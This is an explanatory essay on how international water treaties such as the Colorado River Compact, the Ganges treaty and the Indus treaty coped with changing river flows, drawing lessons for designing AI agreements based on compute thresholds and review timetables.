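# How AI agreements can stay valid when capability trends change: evidence from water treaties and adaptive clauses

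## What does it mean for an agreement to rest on an assumption?

Agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) place limits or duties on the people who build and run AI systems. States can make them by treaty, and companies can make them with one another. The parties have to specify how much computing power a developer may use before the rules apply, how often inspectors return, and how many years pass before anyone revises the terms. Each of these quantities rests on an assumption about how fast AI will advance, which negotiators usually base on the recent past. If the pace then changes, the agreement's effect changes too, sometimes greatly, even though its text is the same.

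States that share rivers have faced the same problem for much longer. They divide water and set rules for dams and shipping with past flows in mind. Most of their agreements assume that water supply and quality will not change, according to *Understanding and Reducing the Risks of Climate Change for Transboundary Waters* (2009), a study by Cooley, Christian-Smith and colleagues for the Pacific Institute, a research group in California.

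### Stationarity and nonstationarity

Water planners use the term "stationarity" for the assumption that a quantity will keep varying within the range seen in its past record. An engineer who relies on it can take fifty years of river measurements, calculate the average and the spread, and size a reservoir to match. Wet and dry years are expected to keep occurring at the same rates, and more years of data only make the estimate more precise. Nonstationarity is the failure of that assumption, when the average, the spread or the trend itself changes. The fifty years of measurements then no longer describe how the river behaves.

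*On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) defines a process as stationary if and only if the joint probability distribution of its states stays the same over time. The paper illustrates nonstationarity with the sum Z = a + bz, where z is random with fixed statistics, like the chaotic swings of weather from year to year, while a and b depend on outside influences and can drift. If Z is a river's flow, a fall in a lowers the average flow, and a rise in b widens the gap between good and bad years. Either change makes Z nonstationary, even though the statistics of z stay fixed.

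Seven of the nine scientists who wrote that paper had started the argument in 2008 by declaring in the journal *Science* that "stationarity is dead" because human-caused climate change was altering the water cycle everywhere. Planners could already correct for dams, cleared forests and pumped groundwater by studying other watersheds where the same thing had happened, but they had no other warming planet to study. The phrase "stationarity is dead" soon spread to ecology, conservation and environmental law.

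It also drew objections from other hydrologists. One is that rivers have long runs of wet or dry decades, so a river with unchanged statistics can seem to be in decline for a lifetime. *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (2011), an essay on the US Geological Survey's website, calls the difficulty of telling such persistence from a real trend a paradox of the field, and adds that many causes of nonstationarity may be much larger than climate change. Milly and colleagues accept that the data alone often cannot settle the matter. They answer that physics gives independent reason to expect a trend, and that a planner who waits for statistical proof risks missing a real change that is still hidden in the noise when the dam is already built. They also concede that nobody has found a suitable successor to stationarity as a basis for planning. The parties to an agreement may therefore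 disagree in good faith about whether anything has changed, even during a lasting change.

### What AI agreements count

A modern AI model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word) across an enormous collection of writing. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, and training rewards it for completing them well.

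Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining compute is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

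Models also use computing power whenever they run after training. By a similar rule of thumb, producing each token takes about two operations per weight, so the model above could write about 30 trillion tokens before using as much computing power as its pretraining did. Letting a model work longer on a problem, or having many copies work on it together, can improve results without further training. Two users of the same trained model can therefore have quite different capabilities available to them, depending on how much computing power they use.

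A capability index measures results rather than inputs, combining a model's performance on many tests into a single score. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer then has no practical way to recall them. Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model inside the company, for instance in its own research, whether or not it ever sells access to outsiders.

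### Four places for an assumption

An agreement can contain an assumption in its unit of measurement, the number it sets, its timetable, or its list of who and what it covers.

An agreement can rest on an assumption about the unit it uses. The United States and Mexico divided the Colorado River by volume in a 1944 treaty, but in the 1950s and 1960s Mexican farmers received water so salty that it damaged their harvests, as Cooley and colleagues recount. A limit on training compute similarly assumes that more training compute means a more capable model, and it misses whatever a developer gains by running a model for longer.

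A failed assumption is easier to see when an agreement has set a number based on it. The negotiators of the 1922 Colorado River Compact promised US states fixed amounts of water, but the river has since carried less than they expected. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold singles out the leading models only while few developers can use that much compute.

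A treaty's timetable can rest on an assumption. India and Bangladesh share the Ganges' dry-season water under a 1996 treaty whose ten-day schedule is based on flows from 1949 to 1988, which climate scientists now regard as unrepresentative, according to South Asian Voices (2026). An AI treaty reviewed every two years would rest on the assumption that nothing decisive happens between reviews. An expiry date rests on the assumption that the parties will have agreed on something new by then. The Ganges treaty expires on December 12, 2026. Hindustan Times' *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry* (2026) notes that its last scheduled sharing season is already over, and The New Indian Express' *Bangladesh 'eager' for India talks as Ganges treaty nears expiry* (2026) reports that, as of December 6, the two governments still had not decided whether to renew it.

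Coverage is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the gap is in what the text leaves out. Only Egypt and Sudan negotiated the Nile treaty, although nine other nations lie upstream. Cooley and colleagues note that 86% of the 145 river agreements of the twentieth century have just two parties. Most such agreements also omit groundwater. An AI agreement that covered only publicly sold models would omit those a developer uses internally, on the assumption that a model matters only once outsiders can use it.

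The right fix depends on which assumption has failed. Parties who lower a compute threshold every year will still miss a model that improves by running longer, because the threshold measures the wrong quantity.

### Three ways to stop working

An agreement can become impossible to keep. The 1944 treaty also covers the Rio Grande, where Mexico must deliver water to the United States. *For nations sharing a river border, dated treaties hinder water management* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2026) describes a study in which Vianey Rueda and Andrew Gronewold modeled the history of those deliveries under various streamflow conditions. They found that Mexico can meet its obligation without disproportionate harm to its own communities only during prolonged periods of above-average flow. Impossibility is a matter of degree here, because Mexico could probably deliver more water if it let its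 own towns and farms go short. Much of the political quarrel is about how much of that hardship the treaty can require.

An agreement can also stop serving its purpose while everyone complies with it. When the Colorado River water reaching Mexico was too salty, a delivery could satisfy the treaty by volume and still ruin a field. The two countries needed long negotiations and several amendments to fix this. Today the average salinity of the water at Morelos Dam, where Mexico receives it, may exceed the salinity at Imperial Dam by no more than 115 parts per million, give or take 30. The equivalent in AI would be every developer staying under the compute limit while the capability it was meant to hold down keeps growing. This failure is harder to notice than a missed delivery because nobody has broken a rule.

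Finally, a party may leave because the bargain has become worse for it. *Climate Change and the Stability of Water Allocation Agreements* (Ansink and Ruijs, 2007) models this with two countries on one river. The upstream country, which can take water first, agrees to let some through in return for a fixed yearly payment from the downstream country. Every year both countries see how much water there is and then decide whether to comply. If either cheats, cooperation stops for a set number of years. In a dry year the upstream country gives up water it badly needs for a payment that has not risen. Below some level of flow, Q̂, it gains more by withholding the water than it loses when cooperation stops. The chance that the agreement holds in a given year is therefore the chance that the flow reaches Q̂, or 1 − F(Q̂), where F(Q̂) is the probability of a flow below Q̂. More years fall below Q̂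 if the average flow drops or if the flow varies more around the same average.

Q̂ depends on how the countries share the water. A fixed allocation gives a country an absolute amount, and a proportional allocation gives it a percentage of whatever is available. In the numerical example, the river carries 40 units in an average year and each country gets 20. If the flow drops to 30, the upstream country keeps only 10 when the downstream country has a fixed right to 20, but 15 when they split the river in half. Ansink and Ruijs put Q̂ at 32.9 for the fixed rule and 25.6 for the proportional one, so at a flow of 30 the upstream country would break the fixed agreement and honour the proportional one. If the upstream country holds the fixed right instead, its neighbour absorbs the whole shortage, so the upstream country never gains by cheating, provided it cannot use more water than an average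 year brings.

That model uses invented numbers, so it can't show how often real treaties break. But its mechanism is convincing: an agreement is fragile when the losses from a change fall on the party best able to walk away. This can happen even if the total gain from cooperation doesn't shrink, as long as that party's part of it does. A developer that discovered a cheap way to build a much stronger model would be in the upstream country's position, because keeping to the limit would mean giving up far more than when it signed.

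States also stop following agreements for other reasons. The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan has been on hold since April 2025, and Pakistan has said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert the water as an act of war, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *India's Water Diplomacy and Lower Riparian Relations in South Asia*. India suspended the treaty after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, so the case is poor evidence of what happens to treaties when rivers change.

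Parties have little legal recourse when an assumption fails. For treaties between states, the general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. Article 61 lets a state withdraw because performance has become impossible, but only if an object indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed, so it would not cover a river that has shrunk. Article 48 covers errors about a fact or situation that a state assumed to exist when it signed, so it hardly applies to a bad forecast, and a state cannot rely on it if the circumstances should have alerted it to the possible error. Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, comes closest. It requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Negotiators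 who spend months discussing the pace of AI development will find it hard to argue later that they did not foresee rapid progress.

Courts have read these exits narrowly. Cooley and colleagues describe how Hungary tried to void a 1977 treaty with its neighbour on building works along the Danube, citing a better understanding of the environmental harm, and how the International Court of Justice refused. The ordinary remedy is to amend the treaty by agreement under Article 39 of the Convention. That requires the consent of whoever benefits from the old terms, which is a strong reason to agree on how the terms can be changed before anyone knows who will benefit.

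### Why rivers make useful evidence

Cooley and colleagues count about 300 river treaties on record, the earliest from 1820, across 263 basins that two or more countries share. The treaties differ in whether they specify fixed volumes or percentages and in whether they have two parties or several, so researchers can compare designs instead of arguing from one famous case.

The records are also long. *Climate Change and Water Variability* (Dinar, Katz and colleagues, 2016) draws on a database of treaties and a separate catalogue of dealings over water between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2008. The catalogue grades each event on a scale from −7 (war) to +7 (two countries choosing to merge). Six decades is long enough to observe many agreements through droughts, changes of government and, in the Soviet case, the disappearance of a signatory.

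Most usefully, anyone with a gauge can measure a river's flow, in units that do not change from one decade to the next. A reader can compare the volume in a treaty with the volume in the river and see whether the negotiators guessed right. But the measurements have gaps. Only about half of river treaties provide for monitoring, and Dinar and colleagues used rainfall from 1901 to 2008 as a stand-in for run-off, the water that reaches the rivers, because yearly run-off figures were not consistently available.

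## How did water treaties fail when river flows changed?

The Colorado River is the clearest example of what can happen when negotiators rely on a measurement that does not hold. The river rises in the Rocky Mountains and supplies seven US states before it reaches Mexico. On November 24, 1922, commissioners from the seven states signed the Colorado River Compact in negotiations chaired by Herbert Hoover, then US secretary of commerce. A compact is a contract between US states that Congress has approved. It works much like a treaty, and no state can cancel it alone.

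### The terms of 1922

The commissioners divided the river's basin at Lee Ferry, in northern Arizona. The Upper Basin is mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and the Lower Basin is mainly Arizona, California and Nevada. Article III, as printed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado River compact*, gives each basin the use of 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year "in perpetuity" and lets the Lower Basin use another 1 maf. The Upper Basin states also promised not to cause the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below 75 maf in any ten consecutive years. That averages 7.5 maf a year, but a wet year can make up for a dry one.

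The commissioners who negotiated the Colorado River Compact expected the river to carry more water than they assigned. If the United States later recognized a Mexican right to the river, Mexico's water would come from the surplus first, and the two basins would share equally in covering any shortfall. After October 1, 1963, any two states could ask for a further division of the unassigned water. The commissioners wrote no comparable procedure for reducing the assignments if the river carried less water than expected. Article V requires officials to determine and publish the yearly flow at Lee Ferry, but no obligation in the Compact changes with that figure. The Compact can be terminated only if all seven states agree, and under Article X the rights it established would continue even then.

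The 1944 treaty with Mexico promised another 1.5 million acre-feet (maf) of Colorado River water a year. This brought the total promised to 17.5 maf a year, or 16.5 maf without the Lower Basin's extra 1 maf.

### What the negotiators knew about the river

The gauge at Lee Ferry dated only from the summer of 1921, so the Reclamation Service, the federal dam-building agency, used measurements from Laguna Dam near Yuma, about 1,000 kilometres downstream. It subtracted the water of the Gila River, which joins the Colorado at Yuma. The commission then assumed that the Colorado gained as much from other tributaries below Lee Ferry as it lost to evaporation on the way, according to Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*. This gave 16.4 million acre-feet (maf) a year. Half of that was 8.2 maf, but the Upper Basin's commissioners wanted 6.5 maf, so Hoover proposed 7.5 maf as a compromise.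 The commissioners thought that two shares of 7.5 maf would leave 1.4 maf to spare.

Eugene Clyde La Rue, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, estimated a lower flow of 15.0 million acre-feet a year for 1895 to 1920. He used gauges upstream of Lee Ferry, and for the years before those gauges existed he inferred the flow from old water levels in the Great Salt Lake. Tree-ring studies decades later gave similar values for the years he had inferred. La Rue wrote directly to Hoover while the commission was preparing its work, but received only a thank-you note.

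*Science be Dammed* (Kuhn, 2019), a set of slides based on the book that retired water manager Eric Kuhn wrote with John Fleck, quotes two conflicting statements about the river's supply. La Rue wrote in 1916 that the river was "not sufficient to irrigate all the irrigable lands" in its basin. Arthur Powell Davis, who ran the Reclamation Service, told the commission's first meeting in January 1922 that there was "sufficient water for the irrigation of all the lands".

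More estimates followed in 1923. Herman Stabler of the Geological Survey used the height of the river at a railway bridge in Yuma to reconstruct flows from 1878 to 1920. Kuhn (2021), in a later *Science Be Dammed* presentation, calculates that Stabler's numbers imply 14.3 maf a year. Davis put the natural flow at 18.1 maf, using only 1903 to 1920. Delph Carpenter, Colorado's commissioner, reported 17.5 maf at Lee Ferry and another 3.0 maf from below it, according to another set of *Science Be Dammed* slides. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because some use the measured flow and others add back the water farmers had already taken out. Even so, longer records gave lower estimates, from 18.1 maf over 18 years to 15.0 over 26 and 14.3 over 43.

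Kuhn and Fleck argue in The Revelator that the decision-makers could have had an almost modern picture of the river but chose to rely on 18 unusually wet years. William Sibert, a retired military engineer who reviewed the allocations for Congress shortly before final ratification, also concluded that the river was smaller than they assumed. Kuhn and Fleck's argument is strong for the years after the signing, when Congress could still have refused, but weaker for the signing itself in November 1922, because Stabler's analysis was not out yet and La Rue's estimate of 15.0 million acre-feet (maf) equals two shares of 7.5 maf. The commission could have believed La Rue and still signed the same two shares, though with nothing left for Mexico or for the Lower Basin's extra 1 maf.

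The commission had an understandable motive for using a high estimate of the river's flow, since it allowed larger allocations for every state and made a deal easier to reach. Negotiators of an AI agreement may be similarly tempted to adopt whichever forecast of progress lets everyone sign.

### Dividing a smaller river

Hydrologists compare years by the river's natural flow, an estimate of what would have passed Lee Ferry if nobody upstream had used or stored any water. *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (Colorado River Research Group, December 2026) put natural flows this century 21% below the twentieth-century average. Over the last seven years they averaged 10.3 million acre-feet (maf) a year, 32% below that average. Those percentages imply about 15.1 maf a year for the twentieth century and about 12.0 for the twenty-first.

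If 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) must pass Lee Ferry every year, the Upper Basin can use only what is left. If the Upper Basin also owes half of Mexico's 1.5 maf, 8.25 maf must pass. The table compares both fixed duties with an equal split, in maf a year.

| Natural flow at Lee Ferry | Left for the Upper Basin after 7.5 | Left after 8.25 | Each basin under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 (assumed in 1922) | 8.9 | 8.15 | 8.2 |
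| 15.1 (twentieth century) | 7.6 | 6.85 | 7.55 |
| 12.0 (since 2000) | 4.5 | 3.75 | 6.0 |
| 10.3 (last seven years) | 2.8 | 2.05 | 5.15 |

The fixed duty of 7.5 maf and the equal split give the same result when the river carries exactly 15 maf. That is close to the twentieth-century average, so for decades the choice between them hardly mattered in a typical year. Below 15 maf, the two rules diverge quickly. The recent flow of 10.3 maf is 37% below the assumed 16.4, but the fixed duty leaves the Upper Basin with 69% less water, 2.8 maf instead of 8.9. If the duty also includes half of Mexico's water, the Upper Basin is left with 75% less.

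The table ignores stored water and the tributaries that join below Lee Ferry. The equal split also leaves out Mexico. If each basin gave up half of Mexico's 1.5 maf, each would keep 4.4 maf.

Either rule would be painful, because cities and farms in both basins have been built around the water they already take. The four Upper Basin states now use about 4 maf a year, not counting evaporation from their big reservoirs, according to *The 1922 Compact is Now the Obvious Elephant in the Negotiating Room* (Kuhn, Castle and colleagues, 2025). At a flow of 10.3 maf, that use leaves 6.3 maf to flow downstream, 1.2 maf short of 7.5 and almost 2 maf short of 8.25. Under an equal split, the Upper Basin could keep all its present uses and add more, while the Lower Basin would lose nearly a third of its 7.5 maf.

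The Compact also left out many of the river's users. No tribal representatives took part, and the commissioners wrote only that the Compact would not affect the federal government's obligations to Native American tribes. Eos reports that a 2018 study by a partnership of tribes and the Bureau of Reclamation (formerly the Reclamation Service) found that 29 tribes hold enforceable rights to as much as 2.8 maf a year. That is more than a quarter of the recent flow.

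### A bad estimate or a changed river?

The neglect of La Rue's science seems to explain less of today's shortage than Eos implies by calling it a root cause. The recent flow is 10.3 maf, which is 6.1 maf below the 16.4 maf assumed in 1922. Using La Rue's estimate of 15.0 maf would have removed 1.4 maf of that gap, and using Stabler's would have removed 2.1 maf. Most of the gap opened later, when the river shrank. Better science in 1922 would have given the states a larger margin and perhaps led them to promise less water, but a fixed allocation based on 15.0 maf would still be hard to meet with a flow of 10.3 maf.

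If the Colorado River still flowed at its twentieth-century average, it would cover current use upstream of Lee Ferry. After 8.25 million acre-feet (maf) passed downstream each year, 6.85 maf would remain for the Upper Basin, which uses about 4 maf. The original overestimate of the river's flow would probably not have caused a practical problem, at least until the upstream states tried to use their full share.

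Warming explains part of the decline. *The Twenty‐first Century Colorado River Hot Drought and Implications for the Future* (Udall and Overpeck, 2017) found that flows from 2000 to 2014 were 19% below the average for 1906 to 1999. It attributed between one-sixth and one-half of that loss to higher temperatures, with one-third as the middle estimate. The Colorado River Research Group reports that precipitation has also declined sharply since then. The wide range matters because one side in the present dispute wants the duty at Lee Ferry to depend on why the flow fell.

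### The dispute over the duty at Lee Ferry

The Lower Basin states hold that the Colorado River Compact requires the Upper Basin to deliver 82.5 million acre-feet (maf) every ten years, which is 75 maf plus half of the water owed to Mexico. The Upper Basin states answer that Article III(d) only forbids them to deplete the river below 75 maf by their own use. On their reading, if climate change reduces the ten-year flow below that level, nobody has violated the Compact.

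The Upper Basin states also argue that their share of the water owed to Mexico has never been set. The Lower Basin is entitled to 8.5 million acre-feet, and the Upper Basin states argue that if it uses more than that, counting tributaries and evaporation, the excess should go to Mexico before they owe anything. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the Lower Basin states reply that their own use is irrelevant under the Compact's plain language.

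The wording gives the Upper Basin a credible argument, since its states promised not to "cause" a depletion and they use little more than half of their 7.5 maf. But their reading would leave the Lower Basin without protection in the years when it most needs it. Commissioners who expected a surplus had little reason to settle the point, because both readings produced the same deliveries as long as the river carried enough water.

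Reservoirs then delayed the dispute for another two decades. Lake Powell stores water just above Lee Ferry, and Lake Mead stores it further downstream. Between 2015 and 2019 the Bureau of Reclamation released 9.0 maf a year from Lake Powell, which kept the ten-year total at Lee Ferry healthy despite the river's poor condition. By late 2025 the two lakes together held less than 15 maf (Overpeck and Udall, 2025, *Think natural flows will rebound in the Colorado River Basin*). The ten-year total falls each time a smaller release replaces one of the 9.0 maf years. It falls faster if the Bureau keeps more water in Lake Powell to protect the turbines at Glen Canyon Dam.

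The US Interior Department issued new operating rules for the Colorado River in August 2026, and Nevada sued. Arizona moved to join the suit on October 16, arguing that the rules could reduce the Lower Basin's supply by up to 3 million acre-feet a year while requiring no cuts from the Upper Basin (Coyote Gulch, *#Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs and ADWR Join #Nevada in Colorado River Lawsuit*, 2026). Arizona faces the deepest near-term cuts of any state, according to Heath's *'Drawing a line in the sand'* (2026).

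Kuhn, Castle and their colleagues estimated in another paper, which Coyote Gulch reposted, that the ten-year flow stood at about 81.2 maf on October 1, 2026. That is well above 75 maf, but by the Lower Basin's count it may already be at least 0.8 maf too low. The shortfall is less than the full 1.3 maf because Mexico has recently received slightly less than 1.5 maf a year. The same flow can therefore count as full compliance or a breach, and the states have no agreed way to decide which.

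The Compact gives the downstream states a fixed right to water, an arrangement that proved fragile in Ansink and Ruijs's model. The Upper Basin states have behaved a little differently from the states in the model. They have stayed in the Compact but adopted an interpretation under which others must bear the shortage.

### An undefined drought on the Rio Grande and the Colorado

The 1944 treaty between the United States and Mexico, which covers both rivers, did provide for dry years. On the Colorado, the United States guarantees Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet a year. If an "extraordinary drought" makes that difficult, Article 10 reduces Mexico's water in the same proportion as consumptive uses in the United States are reduced. If American users cut back by a fifth, Mexico would receive 1.2 million acre-feet.

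On the Rio Grande, Mexico delivers water to the United States. Article 4 gives the United States a third of the flow that reaches the river from six Mexican tributaries, and that third must average at least 350,000 acre-feet a year over each five-year cycle. If Mexico falls short because of an extraordinary drought, it must make up the deficit over the next five years.

The 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico does not define "extraordinary drought" or give anyone the power to declare one. Article 10, which covers the Colorado River, also leaves unclear whether American uses means those of the whole basin or only of the states below Lee Ferry. On the Rio Grande, Mexico ended the 1992–1997 delivery cycle about 1 million acre-feet short of what it owed and blamed drought. Texas farmers replied that Mexico had water and was using it for its own crops. The two governments had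 no agreed measurement to settle the dispute, so they argued for years, and Mexico did not clear the debt until 2005.

A definition would have helped with that dispute but not with a lasting decline. A drought reduces the obligation on the Colorado but only postpones it on the Rio Grande, where the clause assumes that flows are stationary and wetter years will follow. If the tributaries have permanently less water, Mexico begins each new cycle owing water from the last one and with less water to deliver. It is also unclear whether a permanent decline counts as a drought, since the word usually means a temporary departure from normal conditions. The two governments have since agreed on specific reductions for the Colorado in supplementary agreements called Minutes, without having to settle what the phrase means.

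### The Ganges treaty runs out

India uses the Farakka Barrage, a gated dam near the border, to control how much of the Ganges reaches Bangladesh in the dry season. India built it to divert water toward the port of Kolkata, where silt was blocking the channel. The 1996 treaty between the two countries divides the flow at Farakka from January 1 to May 31.

Kryston, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing climate uncertainty and incomplete information in transboundary river treaties*, set out its formula, which counts in cusecs (cubic feet per second):

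- Up to 70,000 cusecs, each country gets half.
- Between 70,000 and 75,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India the rest.
- Above 75,000, India gets 40,000, which is all its canal can carry, and Bangladesh the rest.
- From March 11 to May 10, the driest weeks, the countries take turns at a guaranteed 35,000 for ten days at a time.

The treaty divides most low flows proportionally but switches to a fixed allocation when water is scarcest. At 60,000 cusecs each country normally gets 30,000, but during a guaranteed ten-day period one gets 35,000 and the other 25,000. At 50,000 the split is 35,000 to 15,000. The countries take turns receiving the guaranteed amount, which evens out their shares over a season if the flow is similar in consecutive periods. However, a farmer whose crop needs water while the other country has the guarantee may not benefit. Below 50,000, when Bangladesh is most vulnerable,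 the formula no longer applies and the governments must consult each other immediately on emergency adjustments.

India undertook to make every effort to protect the 1949–1988 average flows in the treaty's schedule, and nobody has updated those averages. The flow has since changed considerably, which Kryston and colleagues attribute to both altered rainfall and greater water use upstream. Governments can influence upstream use, so a falling flow at Farakka is not simply a natural event.

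The India-Bangladesh water treaty provides for reviews every five years. If a review ends without agreement on adjustments, India must by default still release at least 90% of Bangladesh's share under the formula. But the treaty lapses after thirty years unless both countries agree to renew it. If it lapses, India has no obligation under the formula (Geo News, *India-Bangladesh water treaty vital to millions nears expiry*, 2026).

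Bangladesh asked for formal talks in June 2026, a technical committee in August, and again in November for early negotiations, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). On December 6, Bangladesh was still "eagerly awaiting" a dialogue, The New Indian Express reported. As of December 8, four days before the expiry date, the two countries had not announced a renewal. A lapse would begin to matter on January 1, when the next sharing season was due to start.

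This delay leaves Bangladesh worse off than India, because India operates the barrage and can carry on without a treaty. The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026) describes shortages that threaten farming and livelihoods in Bangladesh, which has approved a $2.8 billion barrage of its own. In this case, the upstream country can gain by waiting, so the expiry date doesn't put equal pressure on both sides to update old terms.

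Negotiators could have had a shortlist of workable treaties four years before the deadline, so a lack of technical options does not explain the delay. Kryston and colleagues listed 25,121 possible versions of the treaty, varying the percentages, the guaranteed amounts and the length of the turns. They tested these versions under different changes in sea level and dry-season flow, because less fresh water and a higher sea both let salt into the delta. Sixteen versions were Pareto optimal under most of these conditions, meaning that no other version could improve one result, such as salinity, without worsening another. The study can't show which of the sixteen both governments would accept, because the governments may keep their real priorities secret.

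### The Indus treaty and the attack in Kashmir

The 1960 treaty between India and Pakistan divides the Indus system by river. It assigns the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) to India and the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab) mainly to Pakistan. India may use the western rivers for limited purposes, such as hydropower plants that store little water. Neither country owes the other a set volume, so a dry year does not by itself put either in breach, but each bears the risk that its own rivers will shrink.

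The two countries also set up a Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each side, and a sequence of procedures for disputes the commissioners cannot settle. During the Obama presidency, The Century Foundation, an American research group, gave the Commission much of the credit for the treaty's endurance because it kept day-to-day decisions away from politics. That judgment was reasonable at the time, since the treaty had survived several wars.

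India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty after the Kashmir attack in April 2025 and said the suspension would last until Pakistan ended its alleged support for terrorism, which Pakistan denies. The treaty has no clause that lets one country suspend it, and it continues until both countries ratify another treaty to end it. In June 2025, a court of arbitration hearing an earlier case by Pakistan over Indian hydropower plants ruled that India could not remove the court's jurisdiction by suspending the treaty. India does not recognize the court and rejected the ruling.

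Politics was the immediate cause of the suspension, but India's letter to Pakistan also cited population growth, the need for clean energy and other changes in the assumptions behind the division of the rivers. India had been asking for new terms on similar grounds before the attack. An outdated assumption may have made the treaty less valuable to India and easier to suspend, though it is hard to believe that India would have acted that month without the attack.

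### Separating the river from the politics

Had the flows stayed the same, the Colorado states would probably still be arguing about the meaning of Article III(d), as they have for decades, but the argument would have no urgent consequences. The smaller river created the shortage. For political reasons, the states then failed to agree on new rules in time, and the federal government imposed its own. The Colorado River Research Group describes a system in which judges' decisions have replaced bargaining.

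On the Rio Grande, drought reduced what Mexico could deliver, and the treaty's vague wording made it impossible to show how much of the shortfall was unavoidable.

Changed flows in the Ganges have made the treaty's old schedule less useful and raised the stakes for Bangladesh. But the treaty would expire this December regardless of the flows, because its negotiators chose that date in 1996. The Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship* warns that the two countries risk letting politics ruin their cooperation. India could also have suspended the Indus treaty in a wet year.

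Only the Colorado offers fairly clear evidence that a changed trend can break an agreement. The two South Asian treaties show the limits of good design. Better flow tables would not have forced India to negotiate in 2026, and the Indus treaty had no flow table that could go out of date.

### What the law offers when circumstances change

A party to a treaty with no adjustment clause may plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, provided the change was unforeseen and altered an essential basis of the agreement. A state cannot invoke Article 62 if the treaty sets a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change. A successful plea only lets the state withdraw from the treaty or suspend it, and the article does not empower a court to replace an outdated number in the treaty with a better one.

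Hungary tested the rule before the International Court of Justice in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case, which the Court decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube for electricity, shipping and flood protection. Hungary stopped work in 1989 amid protests over the environmental risks. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute on its own territory, and Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

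Hungary argued that communism had collapsed, the project had become less profitable, scientists had learned more about its environmental effects, and international environmental law had developed. The Court found that the political system of 1977 was not closely enough linked to the purpose of the dams to be an essential basis of the parties' consent. The project might earn less than expected, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the parties could take it into account through the treaty's articles on water quality and nature protection. The Court concluded that even together, these changes were not enough for the plea to succeed. It added that the plea should be "applied only in exceptional cases", because treaties need to be stable.

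The Court also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by putting its substitute into operation. It held that the 1977 treaty was still in force and told the two countries to negotiate how to carry it out. Slovakia returned to the Court in 1998, complaining that Hungary was not complying.

A country whose river has shrunk would have a better argument than Hungary had, because the amount of water is more central to a water-sharing treaty than communism was to a treaty about a dam. But the argument would still be difficult to make under each of the treaties described here, because the changes were foreseeable. The drought clauses of 1944 show that the United States and Mexico foresaw shortages, and the five-year reviews of 1996 show that India and Bangladesh expected to make adjustments. Population growth in South Asia was foreseeable in 1960. Under the Court's reasoning, parties that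 include a way to adapt their agreement also weaken any later claim that a change took them by surprise, so they depend even more on that clause working.

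## What adaptive clauses did river agreements adopt, and how did they perform?

Governments that cannot agree to replace an old river agreement can add clauses that adjust it as conditions change. The Colorado River has an unusually long series of such clauses. The 1922 Compact's shares remain law, but since 2007 federal rules, interstate plans and supplements to the treaty with Mexico have determined how much water leaves the two big reservoirs. Most of these rules expire at the end of 2026, so their record is nearly complete.

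### Triggers at Lake Mead

Before 2007, federal criteria required the US interior secretary to aim to release at least 8.23 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, but gave no clear rule for sharing a shortage when the reservoirs ran low. The drought that began in 2000 made the need for such a rule urgent, and in 2007 the Interior Department adopted the Interim Guidelines, drawing on a joint proposal from the seven states.

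The Guidelines relied on triggers, measured values at which an agreed change in obligations takes effect. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation forecast how high Lake Mead would stand on January 1. If the forecast was 1,075 feet above sea level or lower, Arizona and Nevada together lost 333,000 acre-feet of water for the coming year. The cut grew to 417,000 acre-feet below 1,050 feet and 500,000 below 1,025. Arizona bore 96% of each cut. California lost nothing, because a 1968 federal law ranks its basic share ahead of the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson. Triggers at Lake Powell lowered the yearly release from 8.23 million acre-feet to 7.48 million and, in the worst case, to 7.0 million.

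Under a program called Intentionally Created Surplus, cities and irrigation districts could also save water and store it in Lake Mead. This gave them a reason to save before any cut forced them to. But the stored water counted toward the lake's level, so it also delayed the cuts that a low level would trigger. The lake could seem safer than it was, because the cities and districts might later withdraw the water they had stored.

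In August 2021 the forecast fell below 1,075 feet, and the Bureau declared the river's first shortage. Farmers in central Arizona lost much of their river water the next year, but no state went to court over it. The states had agreed on the size of the cuts years earlier, before anyone knew when they would apply, and that probably made the loss easier to accept.

Rough arithmetic shows that the range of the triggers was too narrow. In a year with an ordinary release of 8.23 maf from Lake Powell, side streams add about 0.8 maf on the way, so Lake Mead receives about 9.0 maf. The three Lower Basin states and Mexico are entitled to all of that. Evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead remove about another 1.3 maf a year, according to the Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026), so the lake loses about that much if everyone takes a full share. The largest cut in the 2007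 Guidelines covered less than half of this loss, and it applied only once the lake was nearly at the bottom of the range the states had planned for.

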